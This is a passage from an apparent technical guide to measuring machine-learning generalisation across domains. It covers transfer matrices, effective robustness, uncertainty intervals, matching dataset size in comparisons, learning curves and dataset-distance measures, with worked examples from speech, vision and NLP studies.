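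Each task has only one average drop because the source drop and the target drop have the same average over a complete matrix, where every diagonal score counts equally often as a source and as a target. The two averages can differ if a study tests only on hard targets. In a toy example from the paper, three domains have in-domain scores of 90, 80 and 70, and the average drop over all six transfers is 2.5 points. Over the three transfers to a harder domain, the average source drop is 15 points and the average target drop is 1.7. Calderon and colleagues argue that studies using deliberately difficult test sets have exaggerated the loss for this reason.

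The source drop also varied more from pair to pair than the target drop in all seven tasks. The algebra explains when this happens. If source and target are independent draws from the same pool of domains, SS and TT have the same variance, and

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)].

The source drop is thus the noisier measure whenever the target's difficulty affects the transferred score more than the source model's quality does. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between ST and TT was between 0.68 and 0.95 in five of the seven tasks. The correlation between ST and SS never exceeded 0.31, so a model's score on its own test set predicted its score on other datasets poorly.

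A model with a small drop can still perform poorly. The researchers also tested large language models given only four labelled source examples in the prompt. On aspect-based sentiment, GPT-4 fell from 51.0 to 47.9, while the best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2. GPT-4 lost far less, but the two out-of-domain scores were almost the same. These models date from 2023, but any drop should still be reported next to the out-of-domain score.

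### Accuracy on the line

Source and target drops describe one model at a time. When many models are trained on the same source, a developer can check whether one does better on the target than its in-domain score predicts.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted out-of-domain accuracy against in-domain accuracy for thousands of image classifiers. They scaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tested on a later re-creation of it, the line explained 99.5% of the variation (R² = 0.995). For 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on images from later years and on each classifier's worst region, R²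 was 0.984. Changing the architecture, settings, training time or number of training examples moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below this line. Taori and colleagues used it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). With accuracies written as fractions, the formula is

effective robustness = acc_out − β(acc_in), where β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b).

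Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), a transform similar to the probit, and expit is its inverse. The slope w and intercept b come from fitting a line to the logit-transformed accuracies of a set of ordinary baseline models. If w = 1 and b = −1, a model with 90% in-domain accuracy should reach 76.8% on the target, and one with 95% should reach 87.5%. Models that match these predictions have raw gaps of 13.2 and 7.5 points, but both have an effective robustness of zero. If the first model reaches 80% instead, its effective robustness is 3.2 points.

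Miller and colleagues proved that source and target accuracy, on a probit scale, fall close to a line in a simple setting. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points, and the target scales the distance between the clouds by α, adds a random offset and scales their spread by γ. For a linear classifier, the probit of the target accuracy is then close to α/γ times the probit of the source accuracy, and the deviation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The result depends on the clouds keeping their shape. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44 when the added noise was equal in all directions, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

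Other exceptions matter more in practice. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. Pretraining can also change the line. On wildlife camera photos, models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed a different line from models trained from scratch, though both groups followed the same line on satellite images.

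Developers can check, without labelling the target data, whether models' in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy follow a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models give the same answer in-domain and out-of-domain. When accuracy followed a strong line (R² of at least 0.95), agreement followed a line with almost the same slope and intercept. The agreement line was also weak when the accuracy line was weak. If the balance of classes changes between datasets, accuracy may be a poor measure to plot, and *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also plots macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

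A high R² supports predictions for similar models on the same mixture of target examples, but it is weak evidence that the models avoid shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show the line because their targets leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they should test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent groups of examples within target test sets for which the line did not hold, even though it held for the whole set. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse on the target.

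Effective robustness on one target dataset may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. At each point in training, they predicted the out-of-domain scores from the in-domain score and subtracted the predictions from the actual scores, much as effective robustness does. The differences for two target datasets rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, with no consistent pattern by model size or training set. One 30-billion-parameter model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

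### Models trained on different data

Effective robustness assumes that the in-domain test set is in-domain for every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and tested both on ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-domain test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when a YFCC test set was used instead. Each group scored lower on the in-domain test that did not match its training data, which lowered its predicted target score and made its actual score look better by comparison.

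Their remedy is to predict the target score from both in-domain tests:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

Under this version, the advantage of the YFCC models, averaged over four target sets, fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. For models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. The fit also improved, with the R² for the comparison of ImageNet and LAION on a test set of sketches rising from 0.281 to 0.937. Large downloaded LAION models, which the researchers had left out of the fit, still lay 7.49 points above the prediction on one target, down from 39.80.

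The method requires enough models to fit a plane and knowledge of each model's training data, which rules out most commercial systems. It also assumes that the two in-domain tests resemble each other more than they resemble the target. For the speech matrix, the training data are known, but five single-dataset models are too few to fit a prediction from five in-domain tests, and Common Voice seems very different from the other datasets. Source and target drops are safer there.

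### Uncertainty

Every score in a matrix is an estimate from a finite test set. For accuracy p on n independent examples, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, 80% accuracy on 2,000 examples gives an interval of 78.2% to 81.8%. Miller and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson intervals, which remain valid for small test sets and for accuracies near 0% or 100%.

Word error rates need a different method, because errors cluster in difficult recordings and speakers. The usual approach is the bootstrap, which draws recordings at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, recomputes the WER, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results. If several recordings come from one speaker, it should draw speakers instead. The WSJ test set lasts only 0.7 hours, roughly 330 clips, so the results in its column are much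 less certain than those for Common Voice, which has 25.8 hours.

These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger out-of-domain than in-domain. When Boglioni and colleagues trained a small model three times on 128 examples from MNLI, it scored 81.6 ± 5.9 on MNLI and 72.7 ± 17.8 on SNLI. Training on so few examples is unusually unstable, but a developer cannot know the spread without repeating the run. Averaging repeated runs does not always remove large differences between models, which persisted on Camelyon17 after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each.

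Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference needs its own interval. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 77% on separate test sets of 2,000 examples. Their 95% intervals, 78.2 to 81.8 and 75.2 to 78.8, overlap, but the interval for the difference is 0.5 to 5.5 points, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two standard errors, whereas the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller.

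The opposite mistake is to conclude that two drops differ because only one of them is clearly above zero. The interval for a drop of 3 ± 2 points excludes zero and the interval for a drop of 2 ± 2.5 points does not, but if the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is 1 ± 3.2 points, an interval that includes zero. The developer has to compute an interval for the quantity being claimed, either a drop or a difference between drops.

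A source drop compares one model on two separate test sets, so the formula above applies. A target drop compares two models on the same examples, and only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the result. If one model alone is right on 140 of 2,000 examples and the other alone is right on 80, the difference is 3 points, with an interval of about 1.6 to 4.4. For WER, the developer can bootstrap the difference by resampling the recordings repeatedly and scoring both models on each resample.

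An average over several datasets is also uncertain because it depends on which datasets were chosen. In *Position*, Oh (2026) applied three checks to leading models on ten public benchmarks: whether the average lead is large relative to its variation across datasets, whether the leader wins on more than 60% of the datasets, and whether the lead remains when a fifth of them are removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check.

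In the speech matrix, the TED model's average of 20.0 narrowly beats the telephone model's 20.6, but this lead fails all three checks. The gap is about a twentieth of its standard deviation across datasets, the TED model wins on only three of the five datasets, and without Common Voice the telephone model has the better average, 13.1 against 15.8.

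## Separating dataset size from closeness to the test data

On TED talks, the speech recogniser trained on 81.5 hours of newspaper readings had a word error rate of 42.1%, and the one trained on 960 hours of audiobooks had 13.0%. The audiobook model had almost 12 times as much speech, so the gap could come from the size of its training data or from how close that data is to the talks. A developer who wants to transcribe talks needs to know which, to decide whether to look for more suitable recordings or collect whatever speech is plentiful.

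Error rates often fall as a power of the amount of training data. If error = a · n^(−b), where n is the number of hours and a and b are constants, then r times as much data divides the error by r^b. Here r is 11.8, and the audiobook model's error rate is lower by a factor of 3.2. If b is 0.25, size accounts for a factor of 1.85, which leaves a factor of about 1.75 for closeness to the test data. If b is 0.48, size accounts for the whole difference. Both exponents are assumptions, and we can't choose between them using the matrix because it has only one training size per dataset.

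Using an exponent measured in another study helps only a little. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained two kinds of speech recogniser on growing shares of an 11,940-hour collection and found an exponent of 0.299 for both. With that value, size would explain a factor of 2.1. But they counted errors in characters instead of words, used test speech from the same source as the training speech, and chose a new model size for each amount of data. The exponent also depends on the task and how errors are counted. It was 0.128 for translation and about 0.066 for predicting the next word. For classifying images, it was 0.309 when only the model's first guess counted and 0.488 when any of its first five guesses did.

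However, dataset size alone cannot explain the error rates. The Common Voice model trained on 693 hours of speech, 8.5 times as much as the newspaper model, but did worse on TED talks, with an error rate of 47.0%. At an exponent of 0.3, that much extra data should have lowered the error rate to about 22%. Something about Common Voice, perhaps its short clips, roughly doubled the model's error rate.

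### A study in which size and setting stay tangled

Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021), in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, had the same difficulty with photographs of faces. They used 12 datasets labelled with up to seven expressions, six of people posing in laboratories and six from films, videos and the web. Models trained on a single dataset averaged 76.4% accuracy on that dataset's test part and 42.0% on the other datasets, where guessing gives 14.3%. The training sets ranged from 170 to 227,120 images, and the largest, AffectNet, was the best source for eight of the 12 targets.

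Suresh and colleagues then pooled five datasets at a time from one setting, expecting models trained on laboratory images to do best on laboratory images. Models trained on images from outside the laboratory did better on every test dataset, including the laboratory ones. But the laboratory pools held between 1,959 and 2,941 images and the others between 55,071 and 281,448, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the comparison. In their regression across all the results, accuracy rises by 10.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images, with a 95% interval of 8.7 to 11.7. Since size was the only predictor, this estimate also includes any effect of other things the big collections had more of, such as variety in faces, lighting and pose.

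Their single-source results include one nearly matched pair. SFEW has 743 training images, taken from films, and KDEF has 784, taken in a laboratory. On the other five laboratory datasets, the KDEF model averaged 48.3% and the SFEW model 32.8%. On the other five non-laboratory datasets, the SFEW model averaged 45.9% and the KDEF model 40.3%. With training sets of nearly equal size, each model did better than the other on datasets from its own type of setting, as the researchers had first expected. One pair of datasets is thin evidence, but it points the opposite way from the pooled comparison.

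### Cutting every dataset to the same size

The most direct remedy is to train on the same number of examples from every dataset. Talmor and Berant did this for question answering in 2019, and their design is still worth copying, though their models are long outdated. In each of their ten datasets, a model has to pick out the answer to a question from a given text. They took 75,000 training examples from each of the large datasets and used the same training procedure throughout, with very little tuning. The table gives the exact-match scores of a model built on BERT, a pretrained language model.

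| Trained on 75,000 examples of | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs) | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA (questions written about CNN articles) | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA (quiz-show questions with web snippets) | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions with web snippets) | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
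| HotpotQA (questions that need two Wikipedia paragraphs) | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 24.2 |

Because every row has the same number of examples, differences within a column come from what the examples are like. The SearchQA model's score dropped least on TriviaQA, which also pairs trivia questions with web snippets. The SQuAD and NewsQA models, trained on crowd workers' questions about single documents, scored only 8.4 and 10.1 on SearchQA.

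Across all the targets, the best score from direct transfer was on average 31.5% lower, in relative terms, than the score of a model trained on the target itself. This estimate favors transfer because it uses the best source for each target, chosen after the fact. It also includes five small datasets whose own models trained on only the examples available, so the training sizes don't match. On the six targets where both models had 75,000 examples (TriviaQA counts twice, with web snippets and with Wikipedia pages), the average loss for the BERT model works out at about 29%, which a difference in dataset size cannot explain.

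The best source varied by target, and a developer usually cannot know it in advance. Talmor and Berant therefore built a mixed training set with 15,000 examples from each of five large datasets, again 75,000 in total. On the five small datasets, none of which supplied training data, a model trained on this mixture scored on average only 3.7% below one trained on the best single source. Variety thus nearly made up for not knowing which source to pick, without any extra examples.

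TriviaQA allowed a still tighter control, because the same questions come with three sets of texts: Wikipedia pages, Google snippets and Bing snippets. With 75,000 training examples from each set, a model trained on the Google snippets scored 60.7 on them, while one trained on the Wikipedia pages scored 48.4. On the Wikipedia pages, the Wikipedia model scored 50.1 and the Google model 43.3. Questions, answers and dataset size were identical, so the losses of 12.3 and 6.8 points come from the texts alone. On Bing snippets, the Google model did about as well as the Bing model, scoring 53.6 against 53.1. Training on all three sets raised the scores to 67.7 on Google, 54.4 on Bing and 54.7 on Wikipedia, but that model had 225,000 examples, so its gains can't be credited to variety alone.

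A random sample of a large dataset may not behave like a dataset that was small from the start. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) tested this by ranking seven methods for generating artificial tables of data, both on four small clinical datasets and on large datasets cut to about the same size. It compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ for each clinical dataset was between 0.57 and 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.24 to 0.90. One family of methods came first on nearly all the cut-down datasets but not on most of the small clinical ones. The study covers only four clinical datasets, and generating tables is a different task from transfer, but it is still safest to apply a matched-size result only to samples of the large datasets at that size.

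### Learning curves

A comparison at a single size also doesn't show what happens at other sizes. A learning curve does, by plotting the error of models trained on successively larger parts of a dataset. To study transfer, the developer draws one curve for each source dataset and one for the target's own training data, and tests every model on the same target test set. If a source curve keeps falling towards the target curve, more source data will help. If it levels off well above the target curve, the remaining gap comes from the difference between the datasets, and more source data won't remove it.

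*Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026), a study of small language models, shuffles the full training set once and takes the first 128 sequences, then the first 256, and so on up to 131,072. Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so increasing the size adds examples without replacing any. Hestness and colleagues also doubled the size at each step, over a 100- to 1,000-fold range, and scored every model on one fixed validation set that didn't overlap with any subset.

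Each point also needs several training runs. *Decoding the decoder* (2026), a study of systems that turn brain recordings into text, used 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of 8,800 training trials, with five runs at each size and the same proportion of trials from every recording day. The word error rate followed a roughly straight line on log-log axes, as a power law predicts. The researchers left the 5% point out of the fit and extended the line to 100,000 trials. They warn that this extrapolation assumes stable data, whereas electrodes in the brain drift over time. The same warning applies to any dataset that can grow only by adding new speakers, websites or hospitals.

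Power laws also fail when datasets are very small or very large. Hestness and colleagues found that image classifiers with fewer than about 25 images per class did hardly better than guessing, and they expect every curve to flatten eventually because some labels are wrong and some cases are ambiguous. The curve flattens earlier if the network is too small. Their speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A developer who sees a curve level off should therefore try a larger model before concluding that the data is the cause.

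*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that larger language models had lower loss (a measure of how badly they predict the next word or word piece) both on text like their training text and on text unlike it. The two losses improved in step, but loss on the unfamiliar text stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. If this pattern holds, more scale keeps improving performance on the new domain but never closes the gap.

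Talmor and Berant's results on the five small question-answering datasets are similar. When they increased the mixed training set from 37,000 examples to 375,000, scores rose by 26% on average. Much of that average comes from DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities. Its score rose 79%, from a very low 6.3 to 11.3. The other four scores rose by between 8% and 17%, or one to five points.

Among these targets, closeness mattered more than size for ComQA, but size mattered more for CQ. ComQA holds questions that people asked on a community website. A model trained on its 11,000 examples scored 51.6, while one trained on 375,000 examples from other datasets scored 31.3. CQ is a set of real Google queries with about 1,300 training examples. A model trained on those scored 30.8, while one trained on 75,000 TriviaQA examples scored 35.4. With 1,300 examples, a model learns so little of the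 task that a large, moderately similar dataset is better. ComQA's 11,000 examples are enough to teach the model much that the other datasets do not contain.

### Fixing the labelling budget

Developers who pay for labels often have to decide how to divide a fixed number of them among several sources. Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *DoDo Learning*, studied this problem using tweets sent to British members of parliament (MPs) and to footballers in England. They divided the tweets into four groups by the target's profession and gender, with 3,000 training tweets in each, and labelled each tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. They trained a language model on all 15 combinations of groups, once with all the training tweets from the chosen groups and once with 3,000 tweets in total, split equally among those groups. The scores are macro-F1 on 12,000 test tweets from all four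 groups, averaged over three runs.

| Training tweets sent to | 3,000 tweets in total | 3,000 tweets per group |
|---|---|---|
| Male footballers | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Male and female footballers | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| Male and female MPs | 0.661 | 0.675 |
| Male footballers and male MPs | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| All four groups | 0.701 | 0.731 |

Spreading 3,000 labels across footballers and MPs, instead of using them all on male footballers, added about three points. Quadrupling the labels for the four-group model, from 3,000 to 12,000, also added three points. With the number of labels fixed, adding women to men within one profession added nothing. Mixing professions did help, though one such mixture, female footballers with male MPs, reached only 0.654.

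The two budgets also lead to different conclusions about which group matters. With every tweet included, leaving out the tweets to female MPs lowered the score by 2.9 points, four times as much as leaving out any other group. With a fixed budget, which kept the training sets the same size, it lowered the score by 0.6 points, so most of the group's apparent importance disappeared.

The test tweets came from all four groups, so models trained on more groups were tested on fewer unfamiliar ones. The gains show that it helps to train on the groups in the test data, but they don't measure performance on new groups. To measure that, Williams and colleagues compared models that had each trained on 6,000 tweets. The model trained on footballers scored 0.654 on footballers and 0.576 on MPs, and the one trained on MPs scored 0.682 on MPs and 0.560 on footballers. The model trained on men did as well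 on women (0.724) as on men (0.718).

In *CrossTrace*, Bouras (2026) applied the fixed-budget design to a language model that writes scientific hypotheses. An earlier experiment in the same paper had compared training on 1,180 records with training on a mixture of 4,720, so it could not separate the effect of variety from that of volume. Bouras therefore trained three more models on exactly 1,180 records each: one on CrossTrace, a new dataset drawn from several sciences, one on HypoGen, an older dataset of computer-science papers, and one on 590 records from each. One score measures the similarity between the generated hypothesis and the one in the real paper, using numerical representations of the two texts. Another applies the same measure to the "spark", a four-to-six-word statement of the key idea.

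| Trained on | Hypothesis, CrossTrace test | Hypothesis, HypoGen test | Spark, CrossTrace test | Spark, HypoGen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossTrace | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.544 | 0.558 |
| HypoGen | 0.567 | 0.769 | 0.488 | 0.609 |
| Half of each | 0.668 | 0.767 | 0.508 | 0.549 |

On hypotheses, the mixed model reached 99.3% and 99.7% of the matching specialists' scores with half as many in-domain examples. Bouras concludes that the model learned a form of reasoning common to all the sciences. The design is sound, but the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The same language model without any fine-tuning already scored 0.680 on the HypoGen hypotheses, 88% of the specialist's score, so the ratio would be high even if the mixed model had learned little from fine-tuning. On sparks, where the untrained model scored only 0.221, the mixed model scored 0.060 below the HypoGen specialist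 and slightly below the model that had never trained on HypoGen. The two datasets also overlap in subject, since 514 of the 1,180 CrossTrace records come from AI papers. With test sets of 107 and 50 records, small differences may be due to chance.

### How many target examples a source example is worth

To put size and closeness on one scale, researchers can estimate how many target examples would have trained the model as well as the source data did. Torralba and Efros, for example, estimated that a LabelMe car image was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL image.

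Learning curves yield the rate directly. Suppose that, on the target test set, models trained on source data have an error of a_s · n^(−b) and models trained on target data an error of a_t · n^(−b), with the same exponent. Setting the two errors equal gives

n_t / n_s = (a_t / a_s)^(1/b),

which is the number of target examples that one source example replaces. If the source-trained model makes 1.5 times as many errors at equal size and b is 0.3, a source example is worth 0.26 of a target example. If b is 0.1, it is worth less than 0.02. Where learning curves are shallow, then, even a modest loss from the change of domain takes an enormous amount of source data to make up. The formula fails if the exponents differ, in which case the rate changes with size, or if the source curve levels off, in which case no quantity of source data may be enough.

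A developer who will train on both target data and another dataset can instead measure how many fewer target examples the model needs. Talmor and Berant trained a model on 75,000 examples from the dataset nearest to the target, measured by how well models transferred between the two, and then fine-tuned it on increasing amounts of target data. It needed 49% of the target examples to reach 95% of the score that all of them would give, compared with 86% for a model that started without the other dataset. This benefit shrank as target data was added. In half of the ten comparisons, training on the other dataset first still helped with all 75,000 target examples, but in the other half, training on the target alone was better after 30,000 to 50,000.

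They also trained on equal numbers of examples from five datasets at once, including the target, and reached 95% of the final score with only 30% of the target examples. Because the model trained on five times that many examples in total, the result shows how much target labelling can be saved, but it doesn't compare training sets of equal size.

In language modelling, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) called this quantity "effective data transferred" (D_T) in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and measured the loss on unseen Python. D_T is the amount of extra Python that a model of the same size, trained on Python alone, would have needed to reach the same loss. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, or 300 million characters.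 The pretraining text had 24 billion characters, so on average about 80 characters of English had the same effect as one character of Python.

When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β,

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are fitted constants. For transfer from English to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Dividing by D_F gives the factor by which pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data. With α at 0.18, ten times as much Python cuts that factor by about 6.6, while a model ten times larger raises it by about 2.4. One source example therefore has no fixed price, and the rate is best when target data are scarce and the model is large.

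English text from the web may include some Python, which would make the two domains look closer than they are. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that, before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. They then added that much Python to the pretraining data. If stray Python had explained the original result, this equivalent amount of Python should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original effect came from English.

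The exchange rate can turn negative. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, their smallest models did better when trained on Python from the start than when trained on English first. The researchers call this "ossification" and suggest that the pretrained weights had become hard to change. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might remove the effect. They also studied only one target and only models that predict text without labels, so their constants do not apply to labelled tasks.

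Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used five targets and a formula that separates what more pretraining can fix from what it cannot:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E.

L is the loss on the target, p the number of pretraining steps and f the number of fine-tuning examples. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. G, the "transfer gap", is what would remain inside the brackets with unlimited pretraining. Barnett, at the research group Epoch AI, fitted the formula to versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model saved at many stages of pretraining. The estimated gap was 2.57 for a made-up encyclopedia about a fictional universe, 1.31 for a statistics textbook, 0.60 for company emails, 0.55 for the genome of a cat and 0.17 for recent mathematics papers.

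Putting the fitted values into the formula shows how the gap determines the relative value of fine-tuning examples and pretraining. For the model after all 143,000 pretraining steps, with 500 fine-tuning examples, doubling the examples would lower the loss on the fictional encyclopedia by about 0.10, while unlimited further pretraining would lower it by only 0.02. On the mathematics papers, doubling the examples would lower the loss by less than 0.01, and unlimited further pretraining would lower it by about 0.03. A developer's money is therefore better spent on more examples for the encyclopedia and on further pretraining for the mathematics papers.

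A small gap does not always mean that two domains are close. The cat genome has almost nothing in common with English, but its estimated gap is smaller than that of the emails, which were in the pretraining data. According to Barnett, the genome is close to random for the model, with an E of 2.68, so there is little for the model to learn in pretraining or fine-tuning. The gap therefore has to be interpreted together with E. The formula also covers only one model size, and a larger model might have smaller gaps.

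### What equal size leaves uncontrolled

Whether two datasets are the same size depends on the unit. In the speech datasets that Likhomanenko and colleagues used, 81.5 hours would be about 24,000 clips of LibriSpeech, 38,000 of the Wall Street Journal readings and 79,000 of telephone calls. The same duration would contain roughly 870,000 words of telephone speech but only 510,000 words of Common Voice, whose volunteers read slowly or leave pauses. A developer has to choose between matching hours, clips or words, and can check whether the sources rank the same with a different unit.

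The number of people or sources often matters more than the number of examples. Most laboratory datasets of facial expressions contain many pictures of few people. JAFFE has 213 images of ten women, IASLab about 1,450 images of 50 people, and KDEF 980 images of 70 amateur actors. A thousand photographs from the web may show nearly a thousand people, so cutting a laboratory dataset and a web dataset to 1,000 images each would still leave them with very different numbers of people. A random split that puts photographs of the same person in both the training and test parts also raises the score on the dataset's own test part, which exaggerates the drop on other datasets. The remedy is to match the number of people as well as the number of images, and to keep each person in only one part.

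Results on medical images also suggest that variety can matter more than size. In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024), a breast dataset with 546 training images was a better source than an organ dataset with 13,932 on seven of nine targets. A varied pool of datasets beat a single collection more than twice its size on seven of 11 targets. The study did not match dataset sizes, so it does not measure how much variety helps, but size cannot explain why the smaller sources did better.

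Label quality differs between datasets of the same size. Crowd workers labelled the tweets to footballers and found the task hard, so Williams and colleagues used a small trained team for the tweets to MPs. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.50 for footballers and 0.67 for MPs. The tweets to MPs were also longer, averaging 125 characters against 84, and 5% of the training tweets to female MPs were positive, compared with 51% of those to female footballers. When a model trained on one profession does worse on the other, the loss may come from any of these differences as well as from the language of football and politics. Having the same annotators label a sample of both sets would measure how much of the loss comes from labelling.

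Tuning can favour one dataset over another even when their sizes match. Talmor and Berant used one training procedure for every dataset, which may suit some datasets better than others. The Facebook team tuned each speech model separately, which can bring out the best result for each dataset but makes that result depend on how long the researchers searched for good settings. Hestness and colleagues' language models fell behind the expected curve on the largest training sets until the researchers searched further, mainly by raising the batch size (the number of examples the model processes at each step) and the learning rate. In a fair comparison, researchers try the same number of settings for every dataset and report that number.

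Finally, the base model's pretraining data can resemble the test data, which is easy to overlook. BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia. Replacing an older model with BERT raised Talmor and Berant's in-domain score from 41.6 to 50.1 on the TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia pages, but only from 58.9 to 60.7 on the same questions with Google snippets. Although both training sets had 75,000 examples, BERT had already been trained on a great deal of text like the Wikipedia set.

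## Measuring how different two datasets are

Transfer matrices and learning curves need at least one trained model for every source dataset. A developer with twenty candidate sources may not have enough compute for that, and would like to know in advance which are closest to the target. In-domainness has no standard unit, but researchers measure it in four main ways. All four take much less compute than training on every source, but so far none predicts transfer reliably.

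### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

The simplest measurement repeats the "Name That Dataset" experiment on two datasets at a time. The developer takes equal numbers of examples from the source and the target, ignores their task labels, and marks each example only by the dataset it came from. A classifier trains on some of these examples and guesses the origin of the rest. If its error rate is e, the proxy A-distance is

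d = 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier error of 50%, no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0. An error of 25% gives 1.0, 5% gives 1.8, and perfect separation gives 2. The formula comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which used a linear classifier on counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs in product reviews.

The measured distance depends on the classifier. A weak one misses real differences, while a large network can pick up on image resolution or file format and give almost every pair of datasets a distance near 2, as it would for the chest X-ray datasets. A developer should therefore use the same simple classifier for every pair and compare only distances that come from it.

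### Scoring one dataset with a language model of the other

For text, the developer can train a small language model on the source and measure how well it predicts the target, usually by its perplexity. A perplexity of 120 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 120 equally likely words.

Perplexity needs a reference point, just as a transferred score does. Suppose a language model fitted to the hotel reviews has a perplexity of 120 on the phone posts, and one fitted to other phone posts has 60. The 60 roughly reflects how hard phone posts are for a model of this size to predict, and the extra factor of two, or one bit per word, measures the difference between the datasets. Both language models should have the same design and amount of training text. Swapping the source and the target usually gives a different number. For speech, the method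 works on transcripts, so it misses differences in sound.

### Comparing embeddings

A pretrained network represents each example as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar examples usually have similar embeddings. To compare two datasets, a developer can average the embeddings of each and compute the cosine similarity, A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), where A and B are the two averages. The similarity is 1 when the averages point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

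Averaging discards a lot, because a dataset of very varied reviews and a dataset of nearly identical ones can have the same average. Maximum mean discrepancy, which *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) lists among the standard measures, keeps more information. It uses a function k(x, y) that is large when two examples are alike:

MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k between them.

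If source examples resemble target examples as much as they resemble one another, the result is zero.

How similar two datasets appear depends on the features used to compare them. Margraf, Cui and Hähner (2026), in *Have I Solved This Before?*, compared 38 sets of industrial images, such as photographs of carbon fibres and metal surfaces. With embeddings from an image network, only 5% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7. With five simpler descriptions, such as edge density, the share was between 87% and almost 100%. To interpret a similarity of 0.8, a developer therefore needs to know how other pairs score on the same features.

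### Moving one dataset onto the other

The measurements so far ignore the task labels. The optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed in 2020, includes them. Optimal transport treats each dataset as a set of piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to move one set onto the other. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, set out the calculation. Moving a source example x with label y onto a target example x′ with label y′ costs

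d(x, x′)^p + d(y, y′)^p,

where p is usually 1 or 2. The first part is the distance between the inputs. For the second, each label stands for the whole group of inputs that carry it, and the distance between two labels is the cost of moving one group onto the other. The two datasets can therefore have different sets of labels.

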